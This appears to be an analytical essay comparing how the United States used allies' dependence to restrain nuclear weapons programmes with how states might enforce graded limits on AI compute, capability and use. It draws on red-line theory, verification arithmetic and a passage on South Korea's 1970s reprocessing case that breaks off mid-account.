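# Yes-or-no limits and limits of degree: leverage in nuclear restraint and AI restraint

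## Dependence, leverage and the two kinds of target

For most of the nuclear age, the United States has used other countries' need for its protection, loans, nuclear fuel and arms to keep them from building nuclear weapons. A country is dependent when it needs something that another country supplies and that it cannot soon replace. The supplier then has leverage, meaning that it can change the dependent country's conduct by threatening to withhold the supply. Many countries now also need advanced chips for artificial intelligence, which few can make, so the nuclear record is an obvious place to look for precedents for how one state might hold back AI development in another.

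The nuclear precedent may not carry over to AI, because the demands differ. People often describe Washington's nuclear demand as a yes-or-no, or binary, target, because a country either has the bomb or does not, and a nuclear explosion shows that it does. Limits on AI would mostly be graded targets, which a country can meet or break by any amount, for example by using a little more computing power or building a slightly more capable model. Four nuclear cases and four AI cases bear on whether a threat to withhold something loses force when compliance is a matter of degree. The AI cases are looser matches, because no binding international agreement yet limits AI development. They are American controls on chips for China, the terms of chip sales to two Gulf states, limits on the computing power used to train a model, and limits on what models can do and how people use them. The last two kinds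 of limit come from laws, companies' own thresholds and treaty proposals.

### How dependence becomes leverage

The standard explanation for why American allies go without nuclear weapons is reassurance, the idea that American weapons already protect them. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, doubted that this was enough, based on the case of West Germany between 1954 and 1969. The case is awkward for the standard view because West German leaders were interested in a bomb even though they had a formal treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops on their territory, and American nuclear weapons to which their own soldiers had physical access, as Miller (2016) points out in *Article Review 50*.

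Gerzhoy argues that a client state may trust its patron today but not know what the patron will do in ten years. A client in a dangerous region therefore wants its own bomb as insurance, alongside the patron's guarantee. Further promises can't remove that doubt, but the patron can make the client choose between the bomb and the guarantee. It threatens to abandon the client militarily if the weapons programme continues, and promises to maintain or increase its protection if the client gives the programme up. The promise matters as much as the threat, since a client that expects abandonment either way has no reason to comply. Whether the offer works depends on how heavily the client relies on the patron for its defence. By Gerzhoy's count, twelve of twenty-seven American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection.

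Miller accepts the German history but finds gaps in the theory. It is vague about how much reassurance is enough. When the Johnson administration dropped the Multilateral Force, a plan to put some nuclear weapons under joint allied control, Bonn began to show interest in a bomb again, although American troops were still in West Germany. The theory also does not make clear why a client that could foresee the threat would start a programme. Miller suggests that the United States had no reputation for enforcing nonproliferation before the 1970s, so West Germany may not have foreseen it.

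That suggestion comes from his own work on sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller tries to explain why American sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes have a poor record, even though fewer countries have started such programmes since the United States began imposing sanctions regularly. He attributes this to a selection effect. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. After that, leaders who depended on the United States for trade or security could foresee what they would lose by starting a weapons programme, and did not start one. Only insulated, inward-looking regimes went ahead, and sanctions failed against them because they had little to lose. Counting only the sanctions that Washington imposed therefore misses the successes, which are the countries that the threat deterred. Miller tested the idea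 on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. According to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of his research, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

There is an exception, and two of the later cases depend on it. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), finds that a credible threat can stop a programme already under way if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. His examples are Taiwan and Pakistan.

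It is hard to prove that a policy kept countries from acting, especially when other things changed in the same years. The reviews of Miller's later book in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) largely accept that the sanctions worked but question how much of the success was due to them. Julia Macdonald notes that exporters of nuclear technology formed a suppliers' group in the mid-1970s to restrict what aspiring nuclear states could buy. Andrew Coe argues that the Soviet Union was restraining its own allies at the same time, in what amounted to collusion with Washington.

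Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, goes further and disputes the mechanism. If an ally wants the bomb because it fears abandonment, he expects a threat of abandonment to make matters worse. He notes that Britain and France both feared abandonment and both acquired nuclear weapons, and he questions how much American pressure achieved in Seoul. The promise in Gerzhoy's two-part offer is meant to meet this objection, but Lanoszka thinks such promises are hardest to make believable just when an ally has stopped believing them. He thinks economic and technological leverage works better, because an ally that needs the patron's money or technology has to consider its own welfare. He does agree with Miller that deterring an interest in nuclear weapons is easier than ending one.

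A civil nuclear industry can create that sort of dependence. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that a country with power reactors is more exposed to pressure, because outsiders are more likely to detect a parallel weapons programme and sanctions cost the country more.

### From uranium to a weapon

The core of a nuclear weapon is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither can be mined, so a country has to make one or the other in a specialised plant.

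On the uranium route, an enrichment plant raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Power reactors commonly run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and weapons usually need about 90 percent. On the plutonium route, a reactor produces plutonium in its fuel as it runs, and a reprocessing plant then chemically separates the plutonium from the spent fuel. Both kinds of plant have civilian uses. Engineers then design an explosive package around the core that will set off a chain reaction on command. After that, the military needs a missile or aircraft to carry the weapon and procedures to guard and fire it. A test explosion, if there is one, shows that the design works.

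The middle of this sequence is the hardest part for outsiders to see. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) describes the production of weapons material as the bottleneck that is easiest to observe and count, which is why most assessments measure little else. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a unit called the significant quantity for the amount of material a first bomb would take, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Its inspectors check whether a state's declarations of such material are complete and correct. No international body has a mandate to look for work on warheads or delivery systems.

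Even the monitoring of nuclear material is incomplete. Under a basic agreement with the IAEA, the state declares which materials and facilities inspectors may examine. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist writing in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2023, recalls the discoveries in the 1990s that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. The agency then drew up stricter rules, which bind only the states that volunteer for them.

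From the stock of material, analysts calculate breakout time, an estimate of how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The arithmetic is simple if one knows the stock and the plant. Levite and Dalton warn that the answer still depends heavily on the scenario, since a state that works in secret would probably take longer than one that openly races. The number also leaves out the warhead and the missile. They place the material within a longer scale of six stages, with times that they call rough:

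| Stage | What the state has | Time to a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | General nuclear skills and plant, with no plan for weapons | More than two years |
| Hedging | A deliberate weapons option that it can still reverse | More than six months |
| Threshold | A programme for material, basic weapon design and delivery | Three to six months |
| Device nearly ready | Finished but separate parts for a crude first device | Weeks |
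| Weapons almost ready | Finished cores and explosive packages, kept apart | Hours to days |
| Deliverable weapons | Assembled warheads on missiles or aircraft | None |

### What counts as having the bomb

A scale with six stages does not fit a yes-or-no demand well, and scholars have long argued about which stage marks the start of "yes." The traditional answer is the first nuclear test, which Hymans (2010) defends in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?* A test is public, and an energy release of several kilotons is hard to spin politically. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, also uses this criterion. Article IX reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that had made and exploded a device before 1967.

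A state can build a bomb without testing it. The United States never tested the uranium design that it dropped on Hiroshima, though it had tested a plutonium device in New Mexico three weeks earlier. Israel has had operational weapons since 1973 and perhaps since 1967, on Hymans's dating, and has apparently never exploded one or officially admitted to having any. In 1977 Soviet and American intelligence discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, and both governments pressed it not to test. The pressure was aimed at a visible event, but South Africa went on to build a handful of weapons in secret, Levite and Dalton report.

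So many analysts moved the line back to the significant quantity. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had argued that if a government can assemble a weapon within days, others have to treat it as if it already had one. Hymans thinks moving the line was a mistake, chiefly because a stock of material is much harder to detect than an explosion. He cites North Korea as evidence. In 1993 an American intelligence estimate put the chance that North Korea already had one or two weapons at better than even. By 2002 the CIA was telling Congress flatly that it had at least one. When North Korea did test a device, in 2006, the yield was probably under one kiloton, a failure by ordinary standards. Documents it handed over in 2008 reportedly showed that it had removed no plutonium from its reactor before 1992. If so, the weapons in the early estimates never existed. North Korea has the bomb now, and Levite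 and Dalton list it among the states that succeeded, but for more than a decade American policy assumed it had a weapon when it probably did not.

Hymans also worries about moving the line because states react to where it stands. Japan has long had more than enough plutonium for a bomb but has never decided to build one. If the world began to call Japan a nuclear weapon state because of its plutonium, its leaders would have less reason to treat building a bomb as a momentous step. Some governments would welcome the label. *The Puzzle of Nuclear Status* (2026) opens with Iran's president announcing in 2010 that his country had become a "nuclear state" because it could enrich uranium to 20 percent.

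The treaty does not settle the matter either, because it leaves wide room for peaceful nuclear work, including enrichment and reprocessing. A state can keep to its obligations and still come within a screw's turn of a weapon, in Robichaud's phrase. Even direct inspection would not always help. A glossary that the five recognised nuclear powers agreed in 2015 defines a nuclear weapon as an assembly capable of producing a nuclear explosion and massive damage. *Ceci N'est Pas une Bombe*, a paper on how inspectors might verify such definitions, argues that nobody can tell whether a device has that capability by looking at it or measuring it.

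Researchers who study the spread of nuclear weapons statistically have to assign dates to all this. They usually sort states by whether they explored, pursued, acquired or possess nuclear weapons. In their introduction to a journal issue, Gartzke and Kroenig trace this scheme to two datasets, published by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way in 2004 and by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke in 2007. In their codebook, Jo and Gartzke date a programme from the year in which a state's highest decision maker authorised it, and they concede that secrecy makes it controversial whether some states had programmes. They treat India as holding back from making weapons until the late 1980s, although it had exploded a device in 1974. A reader who dated by tests could choose 1974, or 1998, when India tested again and declared itself a nuclear weapon state.

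The totals also vary. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) presents a rival chronology and flags where it differs from other scholars' codings. According to the summary on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center, thirty-one countries at least explored a weapons programme, seventeen launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies carries the same summary, except that it gives the number of countries that launched programmes as sixteen.

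How datasets code individual countries directly affects the evidence on leverage. Many datasets, as Miller notes, leave out West Germany, the ally on which Gerzhoy built his theory. Miller's own finding that dependent countries stopped starting programmes after the late 1970s depends on correct start dates. The drop is probably too large for a few disputed dates to explain. For any single country, though, the claim that "it gave up its weapons programme under pressure" involves at least two judgements on which careful people differ: whether there was a weapons programme, and whether it ended.

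### Compute, capability and use

A limit on AI could apply to the resources used to build a model, what the finished model can do, or what people do with it.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single operation on numbers with a decimal point. A compute limit might require anyone training a model with more than a fixed number of operations to hold a licence. Some laws and treaty proposals already contain such thresholds.

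A capability limit applies when a model reaches a certain level of ability, which testers measure or experts judge. For instance, a developer might have to halt work on a model once tests show that it can break into a well-defended computer network without human help, regardless of how much compute went into training it. Two models trained with the same compute can differ a good deal in what they can do, and a developer can often make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools.

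Limits on use restrict how a model is used, but not the model itself. A government could promise never to let an AI system decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but continue using the same system to translate documents or plan the delivery of spare parts.

Of the three, compute looks most like the nuclear material that inspectors weigh. Robichaud writes that enriched uranium and plutonium are the choke point for bombs, and that computing power is most likely the choke point for AI, because outsiders can locate and observe the large server clusters that training requires. In both fields outsiders count a proxy, which a rule limits because it is easier to observe than the thing people fear. Robichaud adds that the comparison is limited, because it is hard to tell from outside whether a cluster is doing something harmful. The IAEA can work because governments broadly agree on what a safe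 civilian reactor looks like and on which nuclear activities lead towards a bomb, and he saw no such agreement about AI in 2023. Separating military projects from civilian ones would not create that agreement, because many people who worry about AI worry just as much about a powerful civilian system that does not do what its makers intended.

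## How a threat can lose force against small violations

A supplier that threatens to cut off fuel, loans or chips is trying to make a breach a bad bargain for the country that depends on it. In the simplest version of the theory, the threat deters a breach when:

chance of detection × chance of punishment if detected × cost of the punishment > gain from the breach

The dependent country's leaders have to estimate all four quantities, and they may get them wrong. Dependence increases the harm from punishment, since a country that can buy reactor fuel elsewhere next month has little to fear from losing its present supplier. If Miller is right, the American sanctions laws of the late 1970s raised the chance of punishment. The harm also depends on what the country would have if it complied, which is why Gerzhoy so strongly emphasized the promise that goes with the threat.

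A supplier that carries out such a threat usually hurts itself too, because it loses a customer or weakens an ally. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat like this can still work if the other side believes it. Pedestrians stop trucks by walking in front of them, even though a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver. But a government will find it harder to convince others that it would hurt itself over a small violation.

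### A worked example

The numbers below are an illustration and do not describe a real case. Gains and costs are in the same arbitrary units.

| | One large breach | One tenth of that breach |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chance of punishment if detected | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cost of the punishment | 10 | 10 |
| Expected punishment | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| Gain | 5 | 0.5 |
| Does the threat deter it? | Yes | No |

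A country that takes the small step ten times gains 5, the same as a country that does everything at once. But if the supplier judges each step on its own, the expected punishment for all ten is only 2, instead of 7.2.

The threat fails against the small breach because the expected punishment fell by a factor of 36, while the gain fell by only a factor of 10. If the expected punishment had also fallen tenfold, to 0.72, it would still have exceeded the gain of 0.5. So a threat loses force against small breaches only if the chances of detection and punishment shrink faster than the gain. Most of the fall in expected punishment here comes from the supplier's reluctance to punish small breaches. If the supplier were as ready to impose the full punishment for a small breach as for a large one, the expected punishment would be 1.6, more than three times the gain, even though inspectors would still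 miss the breach four times out of five.

Repetition helps the supplier somewhat. With a 20 percent chance of detection each time, the chance of detecting at least one of ten steps is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, nearly the same as the 90 percent for the single large breach. This only matters if the supplier treats the step it has caught as part of a pattern. If it does, and the chance of full punishment goes back up to 0.8, the expected punishment for the whole series is about 7.1 and the threat works again. Many countries' traffic laws use penalty points in a similar way, adding them up over minor offences until the driver loses the licence. But someone has to keep count, and a government that has already let several steps pass will find it awkward to explain why the next one is intolerable.

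The 89 percent figure also depends on each step carrying an independent chance of discovery. If inspectors missed the first step because they could not enter the building, they will probably miss the other nine for the same reason, and the chance of detecting any of the ten stays near 20 percent.

### Salami tactics

This way of cheating is usually called salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term back to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to slice off ever larger parts of their own party. Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War, in which either superpower could start an intrusion "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then enlarge it.

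In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling uses the example of a child told to stay out of the water to show how small violations can weaken a threat. The child puts his feet in and explains that he is not "in" the water. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades. Each step is not much worse than what his parents have already let pass, and before long they are shouting at him not to swim out of sight.

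Cutting off an ally for raising its enrichment by one percentage point looks absurd if the same increase last year drew no response. The cutoff hurts the supplying government as much as it would after a large breach, but the harm that would justify it is much smaller. A small breach is also easier to explain away as an accident or a misreading of the rules.

A related move is the fait accompli, which Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, defines as taking something limited without the other side's consent and counting on that side to back down instead of fighting. He imagines a thief with a gun who, instead of shooting his victim or demanding the wallet, grabs it and bets that the victim won't attack to get it back. Of the 36 island seizures Altman counts since 1918, only the one in the Falklands provoked a war. He concludes that a threat can be credible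 against an all-out attack and still fail to deter a limited grab.

That fits the worked example, except that most of these states made one gain and stopped. Salami slicing, in the sense of repeated territorial gains by one state against another, has happened only a few times since 1918. Examples include Germany's gains in the 1930s and those of several states in the Spratly Islands. Territory may be a poor guide, because a state either takes an island or doesn't, while it can raise an enrichment plant's output by any amount. Still, the rarity of these cases is a reason not to assume that a country will make repeated small violations just because it could.

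### Matters of degree and matters of secrecy

Compliance with a limit can be yes-or-no or a matter of degree, and outsiders may or may not be able to see a breach. These two properties are independent, and all four combinations exist.

| | Breach is easy to see | Breach is hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Binary target | No nuclear test | No secret bomb; no AI system with authority to launch nuclear weapons |
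| Graded target | A ceiling on the number of missile silos; an enrichment limit at a plant that inspectors visit | The same enrichment limit at a closed plant; a ceiling on training compute in an unmonitored data centre |

South Africa's arsenal shows that a government can break a yes-or-no rule in secret. Syria also built a reactor under camouflage before Israel bombed it in 2007. But limits of degree can be easy to check. American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos, and anyone who buys a chip can measure how fast it runs.

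Even a nuclear test can be less clear than the table suggests. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans that many analysts took for a nuclear explosion, but no government has admitted to carrying one out. A state can also dispute what a test means. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful. Lebovic (2016) points out in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that the world reacted far more mildly to it than to India's military tests in 1998. He doubts that the excuse would work for a country such as Iran, which has invested heavily in missiles, and he still regards a test as the clearest signal available to governments watching from a distance.

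The two properties call for different remedies. Better inspection raises the chance of detection, but it will not by itself make a government willing to cut off an ally over a small breach. A sharper limit may increase that willingness, though it does not help anyone find a hidden plant. Outsiders may also see something clearly and still misjudge it, a point Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make about dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications.

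The distinction also suggests a way to test the argument against history. If governments plainly saw small breaches and let them go, then secrecy was not the whole problem, and the threat also lost force because compliance was a matter of degree.

### When the evidence is imperfect

Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, analysed how countries behave under an arms control agreement when they cannot verify compliance perfectly and no third party enforces it. One counterintuitive result is that states will use verification technology less often as it improves.

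A much simpler model than Wittman's shows how this can happen. Suppose that inspections are expensive, so the supplier inspects only as often as it must to deter cheating. The other country has no reason to cheat once

frequency of inspection × chance that an inspection finds the breach × expected punishment once caught

equals its gain. The necessary frequency is therefore the gain divided by the other two terms. A better inspection technique raises the chance of finding the breach, so fewer inspections will do.

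The same calculation shows why small breaches are harder to deter. If the detection figures in the worked example stand for the chance that an inspection finds the breach, the supplier can deter the large breach by inspecting about 69 percent of the time (5 ÷ (0.9 × 8)). For the small breach, the required rate is 250 percent (0.5 ÷ (0.2 × 1)), so even constant inspection would fail unless the inspections got better or the supplier became more willing to punish.

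This arithmetic treats detection as something that either happens or doesn't. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* objects to speaking of detection this way, because evidence varies in strength. Traces of highly enriched uranium on a machine might mean secret production, or that the machine came second-hand from a country that had used it. A government that expects inspectors to catch a flagrant breach has good reason to choose one that leaves ambiguous evidence.

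The supplier could decide to punish on weaker evidence, but then it will sometimes punish a country that has complied. Suppose a compliant country runs a 0.05 risk of being punished on a false accusation. Its reason to comply is then the difference between that risk and the risk of being punished if it violates. For the large breach the difference is 0.85, and the threat still works. For the small breach the difference drops from 0.2 to 0.15, so a deterrent that was already too weak loses a quarter of its strength.

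In practice the supplier also doesn't know how much the other country wants to cheat. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) starts from a game in which two players, Blue and Red, know each other's stakes and the odds of detection, but the evidence of whether Red complied is noisy. When Blue is unsure of Red's stakes, one approach, which Weissenberger calls ad hoc, is to maximise "excess deterrence". In the worked example, that would mean making the expected punishment exceed the gain by as much as possible. For the large breach it exceeds the gain by 2.2, which leaves room for Blue to have underestimated what Red stands to gain. For the small breach the expected punishment is less than the gain, so Blue would have to close that shortfall before it could build any margin.

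### Four weaknesses of a red line

A red line is a stated limit that is supposed to trigger punishment if crossed. Altman's *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015) describes a crisis as a contest in which one side sets such lines and the other tries to gain as much as possible without crossing them or firing on anyone. Altman argues that four weaknesses make a line especially vulnerable. In 2017, he and Nicholas Miller, who wrote the work on sanctions, applied the theory to nuclear programmes.

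A line is arbitrary when nothing important changes at the point where it falls. Washington's demand in the 1980s that Pakistan enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent set an arbitrary line, because uranium enriched to 6 percent is barely different. A country can go just past such a line and argue that the violation is too small to matter.

A line is imprecise when nobody can say exactly where it falls. In late 2021 the American envoy Robert Malley warned that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear advances got "too close for comfort" (Brewer and Miller 2021, *A Redline for Iran*). Iran could advance much further and still argue that it was not yet too close. Whether a line is precise is separate from whether it is stated openly, since a president can announce a vague limit on television and a diplomat can convey an exact one in private.

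An unverifiable line is one that a country can cross in secret. Brewer and Miller observed that Iran would still need a year or two to turn its uranium into a weapon that a missile could carry, but that outsiders would find this work much harder to detect and stop than enrichment. An incomplete line forbids one way of getting something but leaves another open. A ban on reprocessing still allows enrichment, and a ban on finished weapons still allows a country to make all the parts.

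In the deterrence condition, an unverifiable line lowers the chance of detection, while arbitrary and imprecise lines mainly lower the chance of punishment. When a country exploits a gap in an incomplete line, the threat does not apply because the country has not broken the line. All four weaknesses come in degrees, and one limit can have several. A graded target is especially likely to be arbitrary, but it can still be very precise, as "no enrichment above 5 percent" is.

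Altman's best evidence again comes from territory. Two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted what he calls a gray area, either an island between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. He finds that these grabs were less likely to provoke war and therefore happened more often. This is good evidence that states look for weak spots, but it bears only indirectly on nuclear programmes and computing power. A breach of a weak line also doesn't prove that the weakness caused it, since some governments would have crossed a stronger line too.

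### Why some lines stand out

If arbitrary lines are weak, strong ones should have some feature that makes people notice when someone crosses them. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, approached this through a coordination puzzle. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had made no plan and could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They chose these because they expected the other person to do the same, not because the booth or the hour was especially good.

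Limits in war can arise in the same way, when enemies cannot negotiate but each would prefer some restraint. Schelling's example is poison gas in the Second World War. The two sides might have settled on gas for defence only, or gas only after a warning, and some such rule might even have been fairer. But any rule that allowed some gas would have raised questions about how much and where, which a complete ban avoids. Rivers and coastlines can serve as limits for the same reason. When an army crosses a river, both sides know that something has changed, and each knows that the other knows, which is not the case when an army advances another three kilometres across a plain.

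Arms control treaties have used the same device. The strategic arms agreements of the 1970s set ceilings on the superpowers' long-range weapons. A 1987 treaty instead banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so a single missile would be a breach. Such a ban doesn't make hidden missiles easier to find, and Lebovic notes that the treaty's critics worried about this.

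A number can also stand out if enough people treat it as special. Uranium enriched to 19 percent is nearly the same material as uranium enriched to 21 percent, but 20 percent is the customary boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, so people notice when a country crosses it. Schelling argued similarly that a small nuclear weapon need not do more damage than a large conventional bomb, and that it stands apart largely because of a strong tradition of treating it as different. A new numerical limit has no such tradition and may need years of consistent enforcement to acquire one.

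### Limiting something more conspicuous

When a goal is a matter of degree, a supplier can sometimes attach its threat to a related act that a country either does or does not do. Schelling suggested threatening the preparations for an offence. A man who means to kick a dog could face a modest penalty for each step towards it, although no one objects to the steps themselves. A ban on reprocessing plants applies the idea to plutonium. The worry is how much plutonium a country could separate, and how soon, but outsiders can ask whether it has a plant at all.

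A proxy such as a ban on reprocessing plants can turn a limit of degree into a yes-or-no limit, but it may leave other routes to a bomb open. A country without a reprocessing plant can still enrich uranium, and centrifuge plants are easier to hide. The ban also forbids some innocent activity, so a government that wants to reprocess fuel for its power stations has a reason to resist it, and other countries may sympathise.

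Lebovic's deeper objection is that looking for something measurable distracts governments from what the other side intends. During the Cold War, American hawks read Soviet violations of the treaty limiting missile defences as the start of a nationwide shield, though the violations were far too limited for that and the United States had committed some of its own. These small breaches worried people because of what they thought Moscow wanted. The alarm faded around 1990, after the Soviet Union had accepted intrusive inspections and agreed to cut its missiles, even though the structure of its nuclear force had not changed much.

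The same breach can mean very different things. An extra batch of enriched uranium matters more if it is the first of ten. But intentions are even harder to observe than centrifuges, and a government that punished only ill-intentioned breaches would give every violator an excuse. A supplier still needs a limit it can check, but its view of the other side's motives will affect how harshly it treats a breach, which may be one reason governments forgive their friends more readily than their enemies.

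### Fitting the punishment to the breach

The most direct reply to the argument from small violations is to punish them in small ways. Schelling recommended this for acts that are a matter of degree, such as foreign aid. A donor that threatens to end all aid over a misuse of funds may not sound serious, because both sides would suffer. A threat to take back a little aid for each small misuse is easier to believe, and if the recipient doubts it at first, a few small demonstrations may persuade them.

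In the worked example, suppose a milder punishment makes the supplier as ready to act against a small breach as against a large one, raising the chance that it punishes a detected small breach from 0.1 to 0.8. The chance of detection is still only 0.2, so to outweigh the gain of 0.5, the punishment must impose a loss of at least 0.5 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8), or about 3.1. That is nearly a third of the full punishment for a breach one-tenth the size. A strictly proportionate punishment, with a loss of 1, would fail because the expected loss would be only 0.16. With the 5 percent risk of false accusation, the minimum rises to about 4.2.

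So scaling works, but the supplier has to punish more harshly than the offence alone would seem to justify, to make up for the breaches it misses. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1968 that a heavier penalty for crime can substitute for a lower chance of conviction. But the supplier may hesitate to impose a punishment that looks excessive, and the calculation holds only if it doesn't hesitate. This problem largely disappears where inspectors see almost everything. With a detection chance of 0.9, a punishment of 0.7 would be enough.

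A supplier's ability to punish small violations with small penalties also depends on what it is withholding. It can delay a loan instalment, hold back one shipment of reactor fuel or refuse a licence for one batch of chips. Military protection is harder to divide. A patron can withdraw some of its troops, but it would struggle to convince anyone that it will defend an ally slightly less in a war. Punishing often is also risky, because every interrupted delivery gives the dependent country another reason to look for a different supplier. A long series of small punishments could weaken the dependence that makes them work. Altman and Miller left the relation between incremental violations and incremental punishments for future research.

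### The case for leaving the line vague

Most writers on coercion favour clear demands, but there is a respectable case for deliberate ambiguity. The Israeli analyst Yoel Guzansky, who examined American and Israeli red lines towards Iran and Syria, argues that an inflexible line lets an adversary know when the other side will act, so it can do whatever it likes just short of the line. He thinks a vaguer line, which leaves open when, how hard and in what way the other side will respond, could also have a considerable deterrent effect, so long as it is not a bluff. Schelling similarly suggested that when the details of a commitment are bound to be unclear, a government that can't be known for enforcing every detail may benefit from being known for sometimes reacting when it did not have to.

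Keeping the line secret can deter small violations if inspectors detect enough of them. In the worked example, suppose the supplier will impose the full punishment of 10 at one of the ten steps but doesn't reveal which, and the other country thinks each step is equally likely to trigger it. The first step then has a one in ten chance of crossing the hidden line. If inspectors detect 90 percent of such steps, the expected punishment is 0.9, which outweighs the gain of 0.5. A clear line at the sixth step would have left the first five unpunished. But if inspectors detect only 20 percent of steps, the expected punishment falls to 0.2, which is less than the gain, so the secret line doesn't deter the first step.

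How well ambiguity deters also depends heavily on the supplier's reputation. If the country thinks there is an even chance that no hidden line exists, the expected punishment for a step that inspectors would probably see drops from 0.9 to 0.45, which is slightly too little to deter it. Every step that the supplier visibly ignores makes a bluff look more likely.

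## South Korea and Taiwan, 1974–1988: a ban on reprocessing

In the mid-1970s the United States tried to stop South Korea and Taiwan, two of its most dependent allies, from building nuclear weapons by forbidding them to reprocess spent reactor fuel. Both relied on the United States for protection, reactor technology and fuel, and each faced a hostile communist neighbour. South Korea gave up a French reprocessing plant within half a year of being asked. Taiwan promised in 1976 not to reprocess, but American officials were still shutting down its laboratories twelve years later.

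### What Seoul wanted to buy

President Park Chung-hee had good reasons not to anger the Americans. They had driven the North Korean army out of his country in the Korean War, they kept tactical nuclear weapons and tens of thousands of soldiers there, and they commanded the South Korean army as well as their own. But in early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to bring home an army division, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. Park failed to persuade Washington to wait five years. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017), a collection of declassified American records, links that decision to Project 890, the secret weapons programme that Park began soon afterwards.

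The programme lacked plutonium. By 1974 South Korea had signed contracts with a French company, Saint Gobain Technique Nouvelle, to design a reprocessing plant and with a Belgian company for a plant to make nuclear fuel. It also wanted a Canadian research reactor well suited to producing weapon-grade plutonium. According to a CIA estimate that Lanoszka cites, a few physicists and an explosives technician had been working on a bomb design since late 1972. He describes the effort as still largely aspirational in 1974.

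American officials began to work this out that autumn. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger received a report that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered that atomic bombs be ready by 1977. American analysts thought 1980 more realistic, and a January 1975 study projected weapons and missiles within ten years. These estimates varied widely, but around the same time a French diplomat confirmed that France was negotiating the sale of a reprocessing plant to South Korea.

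### From "no bomb" to "no plant"

In March 1975 the State Department told its embassy in Seoul that it wanted to hold back any South Korean ability to make a nuclear explosive or a missile to carry one. But Park could have accepted a ban on bombs without changing anything. He denied wanting one, and that spring South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because Canada had made ratification a condition of selling it a power reactor. Burr suggests that Park may have hoped to develop most of a weapons capability in secret while South Korea remained in the treaty.

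That summer, *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* gave Kissinger two options. He could keep pressing Seoul to give up the plant, or he could rely on the treaty, international inspections and suppliers' export controls. Lodal and Elliott had little faith in pressure, since Park would still want a bomb if the French sale fell through. Kissinger hesitated too, and his officials wondered whether he was reluctant to press an ally that already doubted American support. South Vietnam had fallen in April, and Park had reason to wonder which ally would be next. By the end of the summer, Kissinger had decided to oppose the plant.

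The American demand now concerned a signed contract and a building, which outsiders could check far more easily than Park's plans. When a South Korean official said that international inspectors would have access to the plant and offered to admit Americans too, the State Department's Myron Kratzer replied that the main concern was a "plutonium facility physically present" in South Korea, not inspection. Inspectors might well have caught Park diverting plutonium, but only after he had it. Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, warned Kissinger that the plant could produce enough plutonium for several bombs a year if South Korea abandoned its treaty obligations.

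South Korean officials tried to turn the argument back into one about degree. The science minister called the plant a learning tool. Officials at the atomic research institute said it was a training laboratory, smaller than a pilot plant, and that they would accept nothing less. In October the ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, argued that it was too small to make material for weapons. American officials answered that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation. That was enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki, or two and a half times the IAEA's "significant quantity". Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating" and that Seoul might have to cancel the plant if Washington insisted.

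The Americans did not respond by proposing a smaller plant, although they had softer outcomes in reserve. Habib and Lord's memorandum to Kissinger listed a moratorium, which would let Park back down without humiliation, and, as a last resort, a plant under tight inspection. Kissinger put off deciding on a moratorium until he had seen what stronger pressure could do. The yes-or-no demand was therefore a tactical choice, and Washington might have bargained over inspections and delays if Park had held out longer.

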